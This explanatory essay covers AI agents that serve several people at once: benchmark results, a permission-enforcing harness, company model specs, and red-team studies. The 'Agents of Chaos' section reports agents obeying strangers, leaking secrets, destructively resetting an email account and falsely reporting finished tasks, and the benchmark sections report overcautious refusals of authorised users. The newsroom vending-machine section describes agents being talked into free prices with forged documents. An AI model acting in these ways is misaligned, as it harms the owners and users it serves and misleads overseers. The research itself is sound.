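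A hard limit, unlike a large weight, cannot be outweighed by other benefits. The hospital's scheduling manager wants the scanner to close after nine hours because nobody can staff the tenth. If the agent gave her wish a weight equivalent to a benefit of 10, an emergency scan worth 12 would outweigh it, and the agent would book a patient into a room with no radiographer. If the agent treated her wish as a hard limit, it would rule out every ten-hour timetable before adding up benefits.

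But a limit that depends only on rank can be as crude as strict priority. Whenever the agent couldn't satisfy both a director who wants a tidier report and a nurse who urgently needs an answer, it would serve the director.

### Three tests for 26 models

The researchers turned this framework into a set of tests called Muses-Bench and ran 26 models through it.

In the test of *conflicting instructions*, each person has a job and an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for an executive. In one example, a chief executive tells the agent to halt work on a new product and draft an announcement, while an engineer tells it to continue the work and post updates on a personal blog. The agent first chooses which instructions to accept. If it should accept five, and it accepts four of those and one it should have refused, it scores 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 80%. Separate cases test whether it carries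 out the right instructions, using requirements that a program can check, such as a limit of 100 words.

In the *access control* test, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Some people who are not on the list try to persuade the model to let them see it. One score measures how well the model keeps the information from them, and another measures how often it gives authorised people what they ask for.

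In the *meeting* test, the model has to find a time that suits every required participant. In half of the 216 cases it gets everyone's availability at the start, and in the other half it has to ask. A language model played the participants in this test and in the access control test.

| Model (scores out of 100) | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised people | Arranging meetings |
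|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, had the highest average score, 90.5. The leading models are good at recognising whose instruction should take priority. Meetings were the hardest test for nearly all of them, and even GLM-5.3 failed one case in five.

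Averaging the two access control scores would hide a trade-off. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it also failed to help authorised people about four times in ten. Such failures are mostly a nuisance with a salary database, but wrongly refusing a doctor who needs a patient's allergy record could do more harm than a leak.

Newer models will probably do better, though progress has been uneven. The average score for Anthropic's small Haiku model rose from 56.6 in version 3.5 to 75.0 in version 4.5. The average for OpenAI's models fell from 78.9 with GPT-5.1 to 72.1 with GPT-5.2, then rose to 83.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.2 chose exactly the right set of instructions in only 11% of cases, largely because it rejected many that it should have accepted.

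### Conflicts, titles and written rules

Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when people disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 94% to 87%.

In a further experiment, the researchers took the cases with conflicts and gave four models only the top-ranked person's request. Qwen3-30B improved from 60% to 71% and GPT-4o mini from 50% to 56%, but GPT-5.2 hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 74% to 67%. Competing requests therefore seem to confuse some weaker models, but part of the gap must have another cause, perhaps that the tasks in these cases are harder.

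Giving models a register of who everyone is and a procedure for settling conflicts raised Qwen3-30B's score by 7 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 6. The changes for the other two models were small enough to be chance. Clear written rules are still worth having, because without them nobody can tell whether the agent did the right thing, but an organisation can't assume that writing them down will make the model follow them better.

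Job titles can also mislead a model. In another experiment, the researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and told the models that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, which suggests that it relied partly on seniority. This could matter in a hospital that divides authority by subject, where a junior radiographer's word on whether the scanner is safe should count for more than a senior surgeon's.

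### More turns and more people

A model that protects a secret at first may give it away later. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping secrets fell from 99.7 in the first round of messages to 91.1 in the tenth. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 98.6 to 77.8, and by then it had revealed something to an unauthorised person in 36% of conversations. Over the same rounds it became slightly more helpful to authorised people, so it seems to have grown more willing to share with everyone. GPT-5.2 revealed nothing in any round. A company that tests an agent with a single question before installing it could therefore miss the problem.

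The presence of other people affects models in different ways. GPT-5.2 gave an authorised person what she asked for 99.5% of the time when it dealt with her alone, but 60.3% of the time when others were in the conversation, apparently because it was overcautious. Its score for keeping secrets from an unauthorised person was 68.1 when it dealt with him alone and 100 when others were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, kept secrets better when it dealt with the unauthorised person alone.

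For meetings, success fell and conversations got longer as groups grew from 2 people to 20. Some models also settled on a time too soon. In one conversation, a participant named Rupert told Llama 3 70B that he was free that day only at 11:00 or 14:00. The model scheduled the meeting for 10:30 and told him that the time suited him.

When Yang and colleagues kept the participants and their availability the same but let one organiser speak for everybody, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, so the arithmetic of calendars is not the main difficulty. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63% to 94% when it had all the information at the start. A hospital could use this by having the booking desk collect the departments' requests and pass them on, so that the agent deals with one person. The desk would then control what information the agent receives, and departments would have to trust the desk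 to report their requests fairly.

These percentages come from invented offices with simulated staff. Human raters found most of a sample of 60 cases realistic, but the results depend on which model plays the participants. When the researchers used a weaker model for this, success at arranging meetings fell by 3 to 28 points. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than any single score.

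A high score also shows only that a model can follow a ranking it was given. The researchers call their fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation," and warn that relying on seniority alone could reinforce existing power imbalances. They left to future work general methods of combining preferences, such as the rules for adding or multiplying the departments' benefits. If the heads of cancer and orthopaedics have the same rank and both want the last hour, the test of conflicting instructions has no correct answer to score the model against.

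### Rules outside the model

A bank doesn't rely on a cashier's memory to stop a customer from withdrawing someone else's money, because the computer checks the account. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, take the same approach to shared agents. Their system, published in June 2026, surrounds a language model with software that handles permissions and rank. It needs no retraining, and it works in four steps:

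1. A *gatekeeper*, an ordinary program, looks up each person's authority and what she may see. Nothing that anyone types can change this record.
2. A *mediator*, which is itself a language model, plans how to treat each person. It can follow a request, follow part of it, defer it, or refuse it and offer something harmless.
3. A separate *worker* copy of the model writes to each person, using only that person's conversation and her part of the plan.
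4. A *compliance checker*, again an ordinary program, examines every reply before anyone receives it. It replaces a reply that reveals a secret with a standard refusal, and sends back one that breaks a checkable instruction.

A useful feature of this plan is that the agent can follow some of a person's instructions even when it has to reject others. If a manager wants a letter to end with "Yours sincerely" and a junior colleague wants "Best regards," the agent uses the manager's ending. But if the colleague also wants three bullet points, the agent can include them, since they don't conflict with anything the manager asked for.

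Fan and colleagues tried four models on the first two tests of Muses-Bench, with and without the added software.

| Model | Secrets kept, model alone | Secrets kept with the software, before the final check | Authorised requests served | Top-ranked instructions carried out in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6% | 93.2% | 60% → 99% | 87% → 97% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 100% | 99.8% | 72% → 99% | 85% → 96% |
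| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 93.9% | 70% → 99% | 58% → 92% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5% | 98.9% | 26% → 59% | 31% → 78% |

After the final check, all four models kept 100% of secrets, but the checker searches replies for the same strings of text that the test counts as leaks. A model that disclosed a salary in different words could pass both. Judging by the replies before the final check, using separate workers did almost nothing for privacy. Some of the workers serving unauthorised people must have had the secret, since they could not have revealed it otherwise. Withholding it from them would protect it better than searching their replies afterwards.

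The gain for authorised people is more convincing. A worker that serves one person doesn't have to read an argument with someone else who is trying to get access, so it is less likely to refuse that person by mistake. This fits the finding that GPT-5.2 served people much better one at a time.

The checker also uses the same programs as the test to find broken instructions, so the model in effect corrects its work using the test's own scoring criteria. This explains only a small part of the improvement. In conflicts, GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy rose from 31% to 72% before any corrections, and the corrections added another 6.5 points. The smallest model gained most, so an organisation that can afford only a small model may benefit most from such software.

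The software makes many more calls to the model and processes more text in total. In the access control test with DeepSeek, it was still 11% faster than the model alone, because the workers ran at the same time and each had less text to process.

Fan and colleagues test obedience to a ranking, as the original benchmark does. In conflict cases, they count only the instructions of the highest-ranking people. The system did almost perfectly by that measure, but it often had to reject what lower-ranking people wanted. Averaged over everyone in the conversation, it satisfied only 14% to 18% of requirements, so most people would have had reason to complain.

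Moving the rules outside the model also means the organisation has to write them. The hospital would have to replace the single authority number with a table of who decides what, and the gatekeeper would enforce any mistakes in that table. The hospital would also need a secure way to confirm who each person is, which the simulated tests assume is already in place.

### Agents that acted for strangers

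*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a February 2026 test of six agents that had no such software around them. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual computer, had long-term memory, and could send email, edit files and run commands. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an *owner*, who had set it up and could change its permissions, but other people could also reach it by email or through a shared chat server. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

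The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents carried out requests from people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, accepted false identities and took destructive actions. Some reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they hadn't. Unsafe behavior also spread from one agent to another. The researchers also report some attempted breaches that failed.

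In the first of their 11 case studies, a researcher told an invented secret to an agent she didn't own, then asked it to delete an email connected with the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After she kept pressing, it proposed a drastic alternative, resetting its email account, and asked her twice to confirm. She did, and it went ahead without making sure that the secret was gone. The agent lost access to its mail, which left its owner without a working email system, all to protect a stranger's unimportant secret.

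The agent asked before acting, which is one form of deference that designers want. But it asked the person making the request, who had no right to give up the owner's email, and a confirmation protects people only if it comes from someone entitled to give it.

These agents rarely acted on their own initiative and tended to ask people for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to be independent. They were more submissive than corrigible, in the terms of *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, because they gave way to strangers as well as to the people with authority over them. The researchers rate them as able to carry out tasks but unable to recognise reliably when they should hand a decision back to their owner.

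The set-up made trouble more likely. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal assistants. Its security advice is that agents are not meant for several users, and that untrusted parties should not have direct access to an agent's communication channels. Shapira and colleagues deliberately gave such access and removed restrictions that the program normally applies. They wanted to establish that such failures can happen, so their results don't show how often they happen. But people do ignore security advice, and a team that adds its assistant to a group chat recreates an important part of this experiment.

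### A vending machine in a newsroom

Customers generally want to pay less, though their motives are milder than those of people hired to break a system. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs have let Claude run small shops, including a vending machine installed in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* in late 2025. The machine's agent, Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from dozens of journalists in a shared chat.

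Joanna Stern described the results in the newspaper that December. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius to embrace communism, and it announced a giveaway. Another colleague cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and prices fell to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and the business lost more than $1,000.

The companies then brought in a second agent as Claudius's chief executive, to make sure it charged its set prices. This worked until a reporter produced forged documents saying that a board had suspended the chief executive's powers. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

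Anthropic had expected the journalists to test the machine, so the losses are not a fair forecast for an ordinary shop. The second agent, which also failed, learned who was in charge from the same kind of messages as Claudius did, so a document that deceived one could deceive both. A payment system that blocked any sale below cost, as the gatekeeper in Harness-MU blocks changes to its records, would not have depended on either agent's judgment.

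As claimants, the journalists could reasonably suggest products or complain about prices, but they had no authority to set prices. The agent's mistake in the newsroom cost the shop's owners money. If the same agent made a similar mistake when dividing scanner hours, other patients would get less time.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should treat the people who give them instructions. OpenAI released a new version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address." A dispute between two users will often be one of those situations.

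OpenAI's Model Spec settles conflicts through a *chain of command*. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If a hospital built a scheduling agent on an OpenAI model, the hospital would be the developer and its department heads would be users, so the hospital's instructions would override those of the head of orthopaedics.

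This ranks types of instruction-giver but doesn't rank one user above another. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also had a chain of command, under which a later instruction replaced an earlier one at the same level. That rule makes sense for one person, who may change her mind, but when two people disagree, the last to write wins. If the head of cancer asks for the noon slot at 9:00 and the head of orthopaedics asks for it at 9:05, the slot goes to orthopaedics, and the head of cancer has a reason to ask again at 9:10. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged in the new version, so the problem probably remains unless the developer adds its own rule.

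Another change could matter more for groups than for individuals. Under the Spec, the model should control the side effects of its actions and tell people about them. OpenAI has moved this principle from the highest level of authority to the user level, where a user can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but mentions an opinion from Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. That may be right for somebody working alone, since most of the side effects fall on her. But in a shared calendar, the side effects of one user's request often include another user losing an appointment. A user who told the agent to ignore side effects would give up a protection that her colleagues also need. The Spec's rules on minimising harm would still apply, but a cancelled meeting may not count as harm.

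The new Spec does address privacy between people. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing the restaurant for a meal. She has mentioned her pregnancy in another conversation, and the model should leave it out of the message. That answer is plainly right, but the case is easy because her colleagues don't need to know. It would be harder if the agent moved a pregnant employee to the front of a queue and the person behind her asked why. He needs a reason to contest the decision, and the true reason is private. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have answers so clear that they give little guidance for difficult cases.

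These are aims, which the models don't always meet. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that the models now in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec."

### Anthropic's divided authority

Anthropic's constitution for Claude deals with several users more directly. Askell and Carlsmith write that the business deploying Claude can tell it how to prioritise users and what authority each one has. For example, if one user is in charge of designing a project and another is in charge of allocating its resources, Claude should follow each of them in their own area. Askell and Carlsmith compare these norms to those of "complex human organizations."

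The scanner hospital divided authority by subject in the same way, and it could copy its table of who decides what into Claude's instructions almost unchanged. Under the constitution, Claude should also treat instructions inside an email or a document as information, not orders, which is the right response to a forged board decision. The newsroom trial shows that earlier models, at least, did not always do this.

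The comparison with organisations is less helpful where organisations themselves have trouble, as when one person's decision affects something another person controls. A designer who adds a feature to a project uses up some of her colleague's budget, and a manager who sets the staff rota can end up deciding which department gets the scanner. In a firm, the two people would talk or go to someone above them both. An agent can suggest this too, but if a decision is due in five minutes and nobody replies, it has to choose, and even keeping the existing booking favours whoever holds it.

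### Conflicts that the documents leave open

Neither company gives a rule for dividing something among users of equal standing when the business deploying the model hasn't supplied one. This is partly deliberate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. A model that decided alone that a cancer patient's hour was worth two orthopaedic hours would be making a decision that belongs to the hospital's board. The new Spec similarly warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants."

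That restraint is sensible, but an agent that receives two incompatible requests must choose some rule. Serving whoever wrote first rewards speed, and splitting the hours equally ignores urgency. It may do best to tell both people that they disagree, apply a simple default it announced in advance, and refer the question to someone with the authority to settle it. A business could write such a default in a few lines before letting a team share the agent.

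Users can also disagree about whether an agent should stop. The new Spec, much like Anthropic's constitution, requires the model to support attempts at oversight, correction and shutdown. With one user, it is clear enough whom to obey. But suppose an agent is halfway through moving 40 appointments when one department head tells it to stop and another tells it to finish. Stopping at once could leave some patients with two slots and others with none. The business would need to decide beforehand which users can halt the agent and what state it should leave the timetable in.

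The problem is harder when the business deploying the agent also wants a share of the resource. If a hospital's surgery department sets up an agent to divide operating time among all departments, surgery counts as the developer in OpenAI's terms, and its instructions outrank the other departments'. Surgery could tell the agent to fill surgery's list first. Anthropic's constitution forbids businesses to turn Claude against its users, but giving the other departments only the leftover hours might not break that rule. The agent would be following its chain of command correctly, and the other departments would have to complain to the hospital's board.
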